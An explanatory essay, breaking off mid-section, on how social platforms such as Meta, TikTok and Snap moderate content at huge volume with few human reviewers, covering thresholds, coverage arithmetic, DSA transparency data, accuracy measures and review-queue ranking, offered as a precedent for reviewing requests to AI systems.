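# Content moderation on social platforms as a precedent for sparse human review at enormous volume

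## How a post reaches a decision, and how few reach a person

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules about what people post. The rules cover things like nudity, threats, hate speech, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. When a post breaks a rule, the platform may take it down, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. Platforms apply the rules to posts, comments, images, videos, messages and whole accounts, all of which this section calls "items".

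Facebook first moderated content by hand. Users reported what they thought inappropriate, and staff looked at each report and removed what broke the rules, as King and Gotimer, then directors at the company, recalled in *How We Review Content*. That process became unworkable as volume grew. Software now makes the first decision on every item and, for nearly all of them, the only one. Companies that review requests to AI systems also have to monitor an enormous volume with few people, and the platforms have been doing so for well over a decade longer.

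### From upload to appeal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says software checks every post on both platforms against the rules as users upload it.

The check that takes the fewest resources is hash matching, which compares a post with material that somebody has already judged. Software reduces a picture to a hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for it in a list of hashes of known images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Platforms count a perceptual hash as a match if it is close enough to one on the list. The best-known lists hold hashes of child sexual abuse images. Victims of other abuse can add to separate lists through StopNCII and Take It Down, two services that Meta's *Human rights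 report* (2026) mentions. These let a person compute the hash of an intimate picture on their own device and share only the hash. Hash matching applies one human judgement to every later copy, but it cannot recognise anything new, and a wrong entry on the list causes the same error each time the picture turns up.

A new photograph has no match, so it goes on to the classifiers, models that each score how likely an item is to break a given rule. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's classifiers. Some are machine-learning models trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others are simple hand-written rules that catch particular phrases. After the final of the European football championship in 2021, for instance, users attacked Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken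 too long, so Meta added a rule that flagged any item containing both those emojis and talk of football, and combined it with an estimate of the comment's sentiment.

The scores determine what happens next. Above a high threshold, software removes the item at once. In the uncertain range below that, it sends the item towards human review. Below that range, the item stays up, and no one at the company will look at it unless somebody complains. Setting the thresholds is as much a policy decision as an engineering one, and Meta changed its thresholds in January 2025. According to its account of that year, it focused its automated systems on illegal and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, required much more confidence before removing an item, and began to rely on user reports for lesser violations. Meta now generally acts on a merely insulting caption only after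 a user reports it.

That objection is a flag, a signal that an item may break a rule. Flags come from software, users and approved organisations, which Meta calls its Trusted Partners. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain moderation decisions, report on them and hear complaints. It also requires them to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", bodies with expertise in illegal content that a national regulator has approved. Few enforcement actions begin with a formal notice. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that eight large platforms reported for the EU in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported taking 171.8 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, compared with 155,213 after notices of illegal content from the public and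 1,116 after notices from trusted flaggers.

A user's report does not guarantee that a person will read the post, either. Meta states that its software decides whether to act on the reported items it can analyse. The rest go into a review queue, which software orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the item is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. An item's turnaround time is the time from its entry into the queue to the decision on it, but some items never get a decision. When Facebook extended automation in 2020, King and Gotimer acknowledged that its teams would be less likely to review low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing.

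If the photograph comes to the top, it goes to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, who probably does not work for Meta. In January 2022 Meta said its review teams consisted of some full-time employees, who also had other duties, and over 15,000 reviewers employed by partner companies, at more than 20 sites. Accenture has supplied some of these reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The reviewer works through an assigned queue one item at a time, sometimes with added context, such as a note that members of a group use a certain slur about themselves. Hard cases can go to specialists in the company's operations or policy teams, as Meta's *How review teams work* explains. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a mistake that reviewers make habitually can end up in the software.

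The user whose photograph is removed receives a notice and may appeal. Software may also be involved in appeals, but people at Meta still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). A few cases go to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings bind the company, and users in the EU can also use out-of-court dispute settlement.

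### Processed, flagged, reviewed, removed

Published figures on moderation mix four counts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the paper by Avadhanula and colleagues give three of them for Facebook and Instagram.

| Count | What it includes | Figure for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | Every item that software has scored or decided, whether or not a person saw it | "Hundreds of billions" of items produced in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta) |
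| Flagged | Items that a user, an approved organisation or software has marked as a possible violation | No total in either source |
| Reviewed | Items that a person has looked at and decided | Over 2 million a day in December 2021 (Avadhanula and colleagues) |
| Removed | Items that software or a person has taken down | Less than 1% of the items produced in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta) |

Even specialists don't always distinguish items flagged for review from items reviewed. The introduction to the Meta researchers' paper gives 2 million as the number of items people review each day, while its conclusion gives it as the number the system flags for review. The two numbers are the same only if reviewers finish the queue.

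The most common confusion is between videos removed and videos reviewed. IT-Online reported from TikTok's figures that the company removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, which implies roughly 37 billion uploads. Automation removed 178,014,154 of them, leaving about 6 million removed by every other route. People may have reviewed a different number, because reviewers also leave videos up, and a count of removals excludes those. TikTok reinstated 8,838,710 videos, more than the 6 million, so unless many of these were removed in earlier quarters, automation had removed a good part of them.

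Percentages mislead in the same way. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 with no person involved. People were involved in the other 5.9% of removals, not 5.9% of everything Europeans posted, and removals are a small fraction of uploads.

### The coverage arithmetic

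Coverage is the share of some stated set of items that people reviewed. For Meta a rough value follows from two published numbers. Over 2 million reviews a day by around 15,000 reviewers is about 133 each per day, if every one of them worked every day. Over a 90-day quarter it makes 180 million reviews. "Hundreds of billions" of items means at least 200 billion, so

180 million ÷ 200 billion = 0.0009, or 0.09%.

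That is about one item in 1,100. If the true volume was 500 billion, coverage falls to 0.036%, or one in 2,800.

The review count dates from December 2021 and the item count from the third quarter of 2025, so the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Meta does not seem to have published a newer total of reviews, but the available evidence suggests that the number has not grown much and may have shrunk. Facebook (2018) already had about 15,000 reviewers working in 50 languages, and Meta's current overview still gives "over 15,000", now working in more than 80. The company has also begun to hand reviewers' decisions to large language models (LLMs), general text models that can apply a written policy to an item. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that LLMs have already replaced half of all requests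 for human review. If that halved the 2021 total, coverage would be nearer 0.045%.

Hiring many more reviewers would still leave most items without human review. To review even 1% of 200 billion items in a quarter, at the same rate of 133 a day per reviewer, Meta would need about 167,000 reviewers, eleven times the number it reports.

The number of reviews is also small compared with the number of removals. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta said that more than 90% of its Facebook removals and more than 87% of its Instagram removals were correct. Together these figures imply at least 490 million removals. Even if 180 million reviews had all ended in removals, software would have removed more than 300 million items without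 human review. This again compares reviews from 2021 with removals from 2025, and the error counts come from a news report, but the gap is large enough that it would remain after substantial corrections.

A coverage figure means little unless its publisher says which set of items it covers. Low coverage of all items is not in itself a failure, because most posts are harmless and reviewing them would protect nobody. If the set were flagged items, and there were a billion of them, the same 180 million reviews would amount to 18% coverage. Coverage could be higher again for the posts that reach the largest audiences.

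### Precision, recall and prevalence

Coverage measures effort. To judge results, platforms mostly use three other measures, and a small invented platform shows how they come apart.

A platform's users put up 100,000 posts in a month, of which 1,000 break the rules. The platform removes 500 posts, including 450 that broke the rules and 50 that did not.

*Precision* is the share of removed items that broke a rule, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. It matters most to a user who fears losing a harmless post. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught, here 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. A regulator who wants to know how much gets past the software needs recall, because precision doesn't measure what the system missed.

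*Prevalence* is the share of all views that went to rule-breaking items. Suppose the month's posts drew 10 million views and each of the 1,000 bad posts drew ten, whether or not it was later removed. The bad posts then drew 10,000 views in total, for a prevalence of 0.1%. If one missed post had instead drawn 100,000 views, with the overall total unchanged, prevalence would rise to 1.1%, but precision and recall would not change.

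Platforms estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of views, so labelling errors affect the estimate. Facebook (2019) explained that it deliberately gives widely seen posts more weight, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post seen once. Its measure also includes content found too late, content still waiting for review, content that a reviewer wrongly passed and content that nobody found.

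A fourth measure, accuracy, is the share of all decisions that were right. It makes any system look better than it is when the system's targets are rare. The invented platform made 600 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so its accuracy was 99.4%, but it would have reached 99% by removing nothing.

Real reports show the same pattern. In the table that Trujillo and colleagues assembled, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025. By Facebook's own figures, the software missed nearly half of what it should have caught. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 but a recall of 0.0015 for user content. A figure that low may reflect an unusual way of counting more than a system that catches almost nothing. The platforms calculate these values themselves, so comparisons between them are shaky.

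Meta's worldwide figures include precision but not recall. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In the second quarter, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08%, or seven to eight views in every 10,000, which is still a large number of views on a service of this size. The prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.20% to 0.21%, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributed the rise to world events.

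### What the law makes platforms publish

Much of this information is public because the DSA requires it. Online services must report on their moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, must do so every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists what the reports contain: orders from authorities, notices from users and trusted flaggers, the number of items taken down, the error rate of automated systems and, for the largest platforms, the qualifications and languages of the moderation staff. A common machine-readable template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026. Platforms must also send each affected user a "statement of reasons" for a removal or restriction and file a copy in a public database. The eight platforms that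 Trujillo and colleagues studied filed 630 million of these statements for the second half of 2025. The records are weakest on whether a person or software made a decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked practically all of its statements as free of automation even though it made the decisions on the day of posting, a combination the researchers call implausible. The Commission's list also doesn't include the number of items that people reviewed and left up, so outsiders can't calculate what share of posts people review.

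Anyone who builds or judges a system in which software processes nearly everything and people review almost nothing has to work out which claims about it can be supported. A platform can support claims about the items it removed by having people recheck some of them. For the items that stayed up unseen, more than 99% of the total, it can only infer from samples, complaints and classifiers trained on the few items people reviewed.

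## Deciding what machines remove, what people review and what is left alone

The strict threshold for automatic removal and the loose threshold for human review divide items into three bands. The number of rule-breaking posts in each band, and the number caught, depend on where the platform sets the thresholds, how rare violations are and how many reviews people can do. The results are often surprising, so an invented example is useful.

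### Two thresholds, worked through

A platform receives 1 billion posts, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, break a rule. With a strict threshold for automatic removal, software correctly removes 40% of the violating posts, or 400,000, and mistakenly removes about 100,000 harmless ones. A fifth of the removals are therefore wrong, even though the software removes only one in every 10,000 harmless posts.

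The loose threshold catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Excluding the posts that software has already removed, this leaves a middle band of 500,000 violating posts and about 9.9 million harmless ones, roughly 10.4 million in all. The remaining 100,000 violating posts score below the loose threshold, and nobody looks at them.

The platform's reviewers can manage 2 million posts. If they draw them at random from the middle band, where 4.8% of posts break the rule, and make no errors, they find

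2,000,000 × 500,000 ÷ 10,390,000 ≈ 96,000.

That leaves about 404,000 violating posts unread in the band and 100,000 below it, so about 504,000 stay up. Two million human reviews raise the share caught from 40% to just under 50%. Reviewers would find more if software ranked posts by likelihood of violation or by harm, which the next section covers.

The table shows what happens when the platform moves one threshold at a time. The catch rates in the last four rows are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which each extra violation caught brings more false hits than the one before.

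| Setting | Correct removals by software | Wrong removals by software | Middle band | Violations reviewers find | Violations that stay up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400,000 | 100,000 | 10.4 million | 96,000 | 504,000 |
| Strict threshold lowered (catches 60%, wrongly hits 0.05%) | 600,000 | 500,000 | 9.8 million | 61,000 | 339,000 |
| Strict threshold raised (20%, 0.001%) | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10.7 million | 131,000 | 669,000 |
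| Loose threshold lowered (97%, 5%) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 50.4 million | 23,000 | 577,000 |
| Loose threshold raised (70%, 0.2%) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 2.2 million | 273,000 | 327,000 |

Lowering the strict threshold removes another 165,000 violating posts, beyond those reviewers would have found anyway, but also another 400,000 harmless ones. YouTube made a similar change in 2020, when it had fewer reviewers working. Raising the threshold cuts wrong removals by 90% but leaves up another 165,000 violating posts. Software stops removing 200,000 violating posts, and reviewers catch only 35,000 of them because they still read fewer than one in five posts in the band.

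Raising the threshold until the review band is about as large as reviewers' capacity nearly triples the number of violating posts they find, even though fewer suspicious posts are eligible for review. With the loose threshold, reviewers spend their fixed hours on a set of posts that is almost 99% harmless. A good ranking weakens this effect, since reviewers never reach the lowest-ranked posts. However, the higher threshold excludes 300,000 violating posts from review, and they are the ones the classifier recognises worst, such as a new scam or new slang. A platform that trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions will keep missing them unless it also reviews a sample of low-scoring posts.

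How rarely a rule is broken matters as much as where either threshold is set. If only one post in 10,000 broke the rule and the classifier were just as good, the strict threshold would remove 40,000 posts correctly and still remove 100,000 by mistake. A threshold that is tolerable for spam can be indefensible for a rare offence, so platforms need different thresholds for different rules.

### How automation varies by rule

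Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows how the automated share of removals varies with the type of content. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU, 81% of them by automation. Spam made up nearly half the total, and software removed more than 99% of it. Without spam, the automated share was 66%.

Among the other rules, software made 94% of the removals for adult nudity and sexual activity, 77% for child sexual exploitation, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Most of the information needed to judge a nude picture is in the picture itself. Whether "I'll kill you" is a threat or a joke depends on who wrote it to whom, so a classifier given only the words will seldom score it high enough for automatic removal.

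Platforms can also demote a post, so that fewer people see it, instead of removing it or leaving it alone. Meta can do this without finding that the post broke a rule. In the same half-year, Facebook demoted 284,781 items in the EU as violent or graphic, all of them automatically, and removed 26,177. Demotion lets a platform act on scores that would not justify removal. It also makes "no action" a less reliable description of what happens to posts in the lower bands.

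### What users, approved organisations and software find

Items enter the review queue through reports from users and trusted flaggers as well as through automated scores, and people notice different things from software. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, allows a comparison because it separates enforcement that followed a user's report from enforcement that followed automated detection. The ratios below come from its worldwide figures for the second half of 2025.

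| Category | User reports | Enforcements per 100 user reports | Share of enforcements that began with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8,246,730 | 51 | 27% |
| Harassment and bullying | 4,538,512 | 14 | 2% |
| Hate speech | 907,230 | 37 | 2% |
| False information | 795,267 | 0.7 | under 1% |
| Drugs | 520,572 | 50 | 77% |
| Terrorism and violent extremism | 303,137 | 0.7 | 91% |

On Snapchat, software finds most of the drug and terrorism cases, while users find nearly all of the harassment and hate speech. The person receiving a cruel message knows it is cruel, even when the words look ordinary. A platform that ignored user reports would therefore miss whole kinds of harm, even if its classifiers were good at finding the rest.

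The middle column is only a rough measure of how often users are right. Several people may report one item, which lowers the ratio, and a user may choose the wrong category, so Snap could enforce under another. Overall, Snap took 31 enforcement actions for every 100 reports. The 61.8% that Snap lists for sexual content under "% of the Total Reports Enforced by Snap" is that category's share of all enforcements that followed reports, not a measure of users' accuracy.

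Formal notices of illegal content lead to action less often. Users in the EU sent Facebook 653,888 of them in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed or restricted something in response to about 19%. The rate was 35% for intellectual property notices and 16% for defamation notices. When Meta acted, it was nearly always because the content broke Facebook's own rules. It restricted access for alleged illegality in only 5,175 cases.

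Meta removed content in response to 317 of 401 Facebook notices from trusted flaggers, or 79%, a much higher rate than for ordinary users. This excludes 339 notices that led to no action and that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault. If all of them concerned Facebook, the rate would be 43%, still about twice that of ordinary users. Meta judged the notices from both groups, so the rates measure how often it agreed with them.

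The law gives trusted flaggers priority, but Facebook acted on their notices only slightly faster than on notices in general, with a median time of 8.4 hours compared with 9.2. At a meeting recorded by Better Internet for Kids (2026), Snap said that its 48-hour target for trusted flaggers was a limit for complex cases and that its median time was much lower. Trusted flaggers' notices are too few to have much effect on moderation overall. In the second half of 2025 they led to 407 actions on Snapchat, 120 on TikTok and 84 on YouTube across the EU, according to the platforms' own counts in the reports that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The researchers also point to trusted flaggers' limited resources.

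Software appears to be the most accurate of the three, but its precision is not comparable with the success rate of user reports, because platforms let software act alone mainly where it is confident. Trujillo and colleagues list self-reported precision for automated moderation of 0.94 at Snapchat, 0.97 at Instagram and nearly 0.98 at TikTok, but only 0.86 for YouTube's user content. When software only passes an item to a reviewer, it can be wrong most of the time. In the worked example, software removes posts with 80% precision, but fewer than 5% of the posts in the middle band break the rule.

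### Mass flagging

Reporting a post takes a few seconds, so a group that dislikes someone can report the same harmless post thousands of times. If the platform treats the number of reports as evidence, the group can push the post up the review queue or trigger an automatic restriction. If the platform sends every report to a person, the group can use up reviewers' time. Neither Snap nor Meta separates coordinated reports from honest ones in its figures, so the scale of the abuse is hard to establish.

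Grouping reports by item is the simplest defence. TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, covering 30,128 separate items, according to Social Media Today. A queue of items would therefore be just over half as long as a queue of reports. When Meta receives duplicate legal notices, it applies its original manual decision to them. This saves reviewers' time and prevents contradictory rulings, but if the first decision was wrong, further notices will not get it corrected.

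The DSA also requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This works against a persistent individual but does little against a thousand accounts that each send one bad report. To catch those, a platform would have to look for signs of coordination, such as many reports arriving together from accounts that rarely report anything.

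### Reports that no person reads

Whether a person reads a complaint about a post can depend on which form the user fills in. Meta states that people review every formal notice of illegal content on Facebook in the EU, except duplicates. When users report a post for breaking Facebook's own rules, software decides the cases it can analyse.

Snapchat's users sent 22.1 million in-app reports in the second half of 2025, about 120,000 a day. For reports that led to enforcement, the median time to action was about one minute, which Snap credits to better prioritisation and automated technology. At that speed, software probably closes many reports alone, but Snap does not publish how many. The median also excludes reports that Snap closed without taking action, where a reader would most want to know whether a person looked. People do review every notice from trusted flaggers, according to the statement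 that Trujillo and colleagues cite.

Tumblr's owner, Automattic, promises the opposite in *Digital Services Act*: "If you send in a report, a human being will review it." The same goes for appeals. Tumblr still uses hashing, spam filters and classifiers to find prohibited material, and the promise doesn't cover who checks items that nobody reported.

Judging by Snap's numbers, a platform may not need to be as small as Tumblr to keep such a promise. Tumblr has fewer than 22.5 million monthly users in the EU, compared with Facebook's 262 million. If each person did 133 reviews a day, the rate calculated earlier for Meta's reviewers, about 900 people working every day, or 1,300 with weekends off, could read every in-app report that Snap receives worldwide. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) says that Snap listed 1,545 moderators in its 2023 report for the EU. This estimate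 is crude, because those moderators have other work and some reports take much longer than others, but it indicates that a service of Snap's size could have people read every report, though not every post, if it chose to pay for it.

### Automated shares in the second half of 2025

In the common template for DSA reports, first used for the second half of 2025, platforms report the proportion of decisions made with full or partial automation (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, 2026).

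The clearest figure is for TikTok. Social Media Today reported that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review, and that the company confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as correct. The 93.8% is a share of about 112 million removals, which included advertisements, shop listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automation's share of video removals worldwide was lower, at 91% in the third quarter of 2025 and 87% in the fourth, calculated from TikTok's counts in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

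The other companies' figures measure different things again.

| Platform | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93.8% (Social Media Today) | Violating content in the EU that software acted on without human review |
| TikTok | 91% (Trujillo and colleagues) | Entries in the EU database marked as fully automated |
| Snapchat | 34% (calculated from Snap) | Enforcements worldwide that began with automated detection, whoever made the decision |
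| Facebook and Instagram | 0% (Trujillo and colleagues) | Entries in the EU database marked as fully automated |
| Facebook | 81% (calculated from Meta) | Removals of ordinary content in the EU by automation, first half of 2025 |
| Pinterest | 99% (Trujillo and colleagues) | Entries in the EU database with manual detection and a partly automated decision |

YouTube does not fit in the table. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's own report gave a much higher share of automated actions than its database entries did, for both user content and advertisements. For advertisements, the two sources gave nearly the same total number of actions, 48.3 million and 49.0 million, but different counts of how many were automated.

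### What the DSA database shows

Each entry in the public database of statements of reasons lists the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, the countries where it applies, the dates of the post and the decision, and whether the platform used automation to detect the item and to decide on it. An entry contains neither the post nor a link to it, so outsiders can count decisions but can't check whether they were right. Platforms also don't have to give the language of the post, so nobody can test whether software makes more decisions in Finnish than in French.

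Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million entries in the database from September 2023 to January 2024 and found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across Europe. Automated decisions were faster than manual ones, which took a median of more than 30 days for TikTok in France. The European Commission reports that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms.

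The database and the platforms' own reports should describe the same actions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts for the second half of 2025, looking at actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. Facebook filed 184 million entries in the database and reported 172 million actions, while TikTok filed 169 million entries and reported 259 million actions. YouTube filed only 170,000 entries for user content but reported 30 million actions, and X filed none but reported 21 million. Platforms also filed some entries late, with a median delay of 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, although the law requires filing "without undue delay".

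"Automated" varies so much partly because it can describe either how the platform found an item or how it decided what to do with it. Software may flag a post that a person then removes, or a user may report one that software then removes. The database also has a "partially automated" category, but the instructions do not define where it begins. If a reviewer removes one picture and software then removes 10,000 copies, one company could record 10,001 manual decisions, while another could record one manual decision and 10,000 automated ones. Meta in effect takes the first approach to legal notices, since it counts duplicates under manual review. Pinterest may be doing something similar when it marks 99% of its entries as partly automated while claiming in its report that software alone does most of the moderation.

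Trujillo and colleagues tested how much the middle category matters by counting partly and fully automated decisions together. This made the difference between Facebook's two records relatively small, so much of the contradiction seems to come from labelling. Very large gaps remained for Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn. The researchers suspect that separate teams at some companies prepare the two sets of data. Comparing platforms by their share of automated decisions is therefore unreliable, and even a change over time within one platform may reflect a change in how the company fills in the form.

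### Meta's change of January 2025

When Meta began relying on user reports for less serious violations in January 2025, it raised its equivalent of the strict threshold in the worked example. For some rules, it also stopped using software to send content to the middle band.

Meta had given its main reason a month earlier, in a statement quoted by Nightingale. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high" and that harmless content came down too often. This reasoning has some force because, as the example shows, a small error rate applied to a billion harmless posts produces many wrong removals. Mistakenly removing a mildly insulting comment may well do more harm than leaving it up until somebody objects.

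Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began, while the prevalence of violating content had stayed about the same in most areas. Adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to increase on Instagram, but Meta attributed this to better measurement and said that actual views had not risen. Violent and graphic content did increase on Facebook, which Meta attributed to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Meta later adjusted its automated proactive detection, which helped reduce the prevalence of this content from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% by the end of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

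The 75% drop in mistakes does not by itself show that Meta's judgement improved, because a platform that removes a quarter as much will make a quarter as many mistakes with the same judgement. To show better judgement, Meta would need to compare precision before and after the change, but it first published its global precision for the third quarter of 2025. There is some evidence that volume fell sharply. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* reports that the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found a 74% cut in moderation on Instagram in the EU during 2025, as a result of Meta's new policies and approach. The two percentages may be close by coincidence, since one concerns mistakes in the United States and the other all moderation of one service in Europe. But Meta's published numbers do not rule out that fewer removals account for most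 of the drop in mistakes.

Stable prevalence is better evidence for Meta's case, because we would expect it if most of the removals Meta stopped making had been unnecessary or had involved posts that few people saw. But prevalence is an average over all views, so abuse aimed at one person may barely change it and still drive that person off the service.

Critics can also point out that a user has to see a post before reporting it, and that this user is often the person the post was meant to hurt. In a closed group whose members all approve of a hateful post, nobody may report it. Relying on user reports should do the least damage for bullying, where software made only 15% of Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025 and platforms already depended on people to complain. For hateful conduct, software still made about half of the removals, so user reports would have to replace much more.

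The reporting tools also have to work. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the European Commission's preliminary finding that neither Facebook nor Instagram gave users a simple way to flag illegal content. The finding concerns legal notices, which are separate from ordinary reports, but it is still awkward for Meta, which had just made users' complaints its main way of detecting lesser violations.

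For the second half of 2025, Instagram reported a recall of 0.73 for its automated moderation in the EU and Facebook reported 0.52, both well below TikTok's 0.94. Raising the threshold would produce high precision and low recall. Recall from 2024, calculated the same way for the same rules, would show how much of the gap dates from Meta's decision.

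## Ordering the review queue when most of it will never be read

If reviewers can read only part of the queue, its order determines which posts get a human decision. A sensible order depends on how harmful a post may be, how many people are about to see it, how sure the software is and how busy the reviewers are.

### From first come, first served to ranking

The simplest order is the order of arrival. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how Reddit's volunteer moderators use the site's review queue, found that some work this way. One said that all that mattered was reviewing every report. Arrival order is reasonable for someone who clears the whole queue, because the order affects only how long each post waits. Other moderators set priorities, and these conflict. One reviews posts reported by people before anything caught by software. Another advises newcomers to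 do the same but personally starts with what the software caught.

Reviewing posts in arrival order fails when more come in than reviewers can read. Suppose a queue receives five times as many posts a day as its reviewers can handle. After ten days they have finished only the posts from the first two days, so they are reading eight-day-old posts, and the delay is still growing. By then a decision prevents little harm. Meta says that most views happen while content is fresh, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*.

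Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta says too many of these posts were trivial or plainly harmless, and that the reviewers' decisions did little to improve its software. The company first gave each type of violation its own risk score and a fixed share of reviewers, but the shares could not adjust to sudden changes in what people posted. It then moved to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), that scored a post for all violations at once. WPIE was more accurate overall but less precise on a particular violation than a model built for it. By January 2022, Meta was placing posts about terrorism and suicide, among others, near the top of the queue, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*.

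### Meta's ranking system in 2021

Avadhanula and colleagues describe the system that replaced WPIE, as it stood in 2021. It brought back the specialised models and combined their scores.

Scores from different models are not comparable. Posts that get 0.8 from a nudity model may nearly always break the rules, while most posts that get 0.8 from a bullying model may be harmless. Meta therefore calibrates the scores using reviewers' decisions. Each decision gives the post a severity, which is zero if the post broke no rule. For each range of each model's scores, the system fits a multiplier that converts the score into the severity reviewers have found in that range.

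Suppose posts that score 0.8 for nudity have had an average severity of 2.4, and posts that score 0.8 for bullying an average of 0.4. The multipliers are then 3 and 0.5. A new post that scores 0.8 on both models has calibrated scores of 2.4 and 0.4, and the system uses the higher one. Because harmless posts count as zero in the averages, the calibrated score combines likelihood and severity. A score of 2.4 could mean that a post is certain to be a violation of severity 2.4, or that it has a 30% chance of being one of severity 8.

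Taking the highest score prevents one model's warning from being diluted by dozens of models that found nothing. Engineers can also trace a post's rank to a single model, which helps when something goes wrong. But one badly calibrated model can send harmless posts to the top until reviewers' decisions bring its multiplier down. Meta updated the multipliers every five minutes and gave older decisions less weight, because users keep changing their wording to avoid detection.

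The calibrated severity then goes into a formula for the value of removing a post:

value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta predicts a post's views from the history of similar posts by similar users, using a statistical model in which each burst of attention makes more attention likely. The constant is there for severe posts that few people will see, because a post with no expected views would otherwise have no value, however dangerous it was.

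### The constant as a policy choice

Two invented posts, a mild insult by a popular account and a threat in a small group, show how much the queue's order depends on the constant.

| Post | Predicted views | Expected severity | Value with a constant of 1,000 | Value with a constant of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 50,000 | 0.2 | 10,200 | 10,400 |
| Threat | 100 | 8 | 8,800 | 16,800 |

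With a constant of 1,000 the insult comes first, and with 2,000 the threat does. The order changes at about 1,180.

Setting the constant is a policy choice, as is setting the severity scale. Someone has to decide how much exposure to a mild insult is as bad as a threat that hardly anyone sees, and better predictions would not settle that. Avadhanula and colleagues say that Meta tunes the constant to give enough priority to severe posts that are not going viral. They publish neither the constant nor the severity scale, so an outsider can't work out which of these two posts Meta's reviewers would have seen first.

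### Why the system ranks by how fast value changes

A high-value post can sometimes wait. Suppose two posts are equally severe, but post A will get 72,000 views spread evenly over the next 30 days, or 100 an hour, while post B will get 10,000 views in the next five hours, or 2,000 an hour. Ranking by total value puts A first, which allows 2,000 views of B if a reviewer reaches it an hour later. Reviewing B first and A an hour later allows only 100 views of A. Meta therefore ranked posts by the estimated rate at which their value was changing.

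This is a version of the *cμ* rule from queueing theory, where *c* is the cost of leaving a job waiting for one more unit of time and *μ* is the rate at which a worker can finish such jobs. The full rule accounts for review time as well as harm. If B were a video that took ten minutes to review and A a caption that took thirty seconds, the two would tie.

Ranking posts by how quickly their value falls appears to undo some of the protection that the constant gives. The constant does not change over time, so it drops out of the rate of change if severity is also fixed. The threat in the small group has a high value but, by this measure, loses very little of it while it waits. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain how the deployed system dealt with this. In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's rule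 as the probability of a violation multiplied by the views in the last period, with no constant. Their description is a simplification, but two of them work at Meta and also worked on the 2021 system. Anyone who builds a queue like this should check that the final ranking protects rarely seen posts, as well as the formula for value.

### Spending reviews on uncertain posts

Meta learns a post's true severity only when a reviewer reads it. If the first few posts that a new scam-detection model flags happen to be harmless, the model's multiplier falls. The posts it flags later then rank too low in the queue for anyone to read, so the multiplier never recovers.

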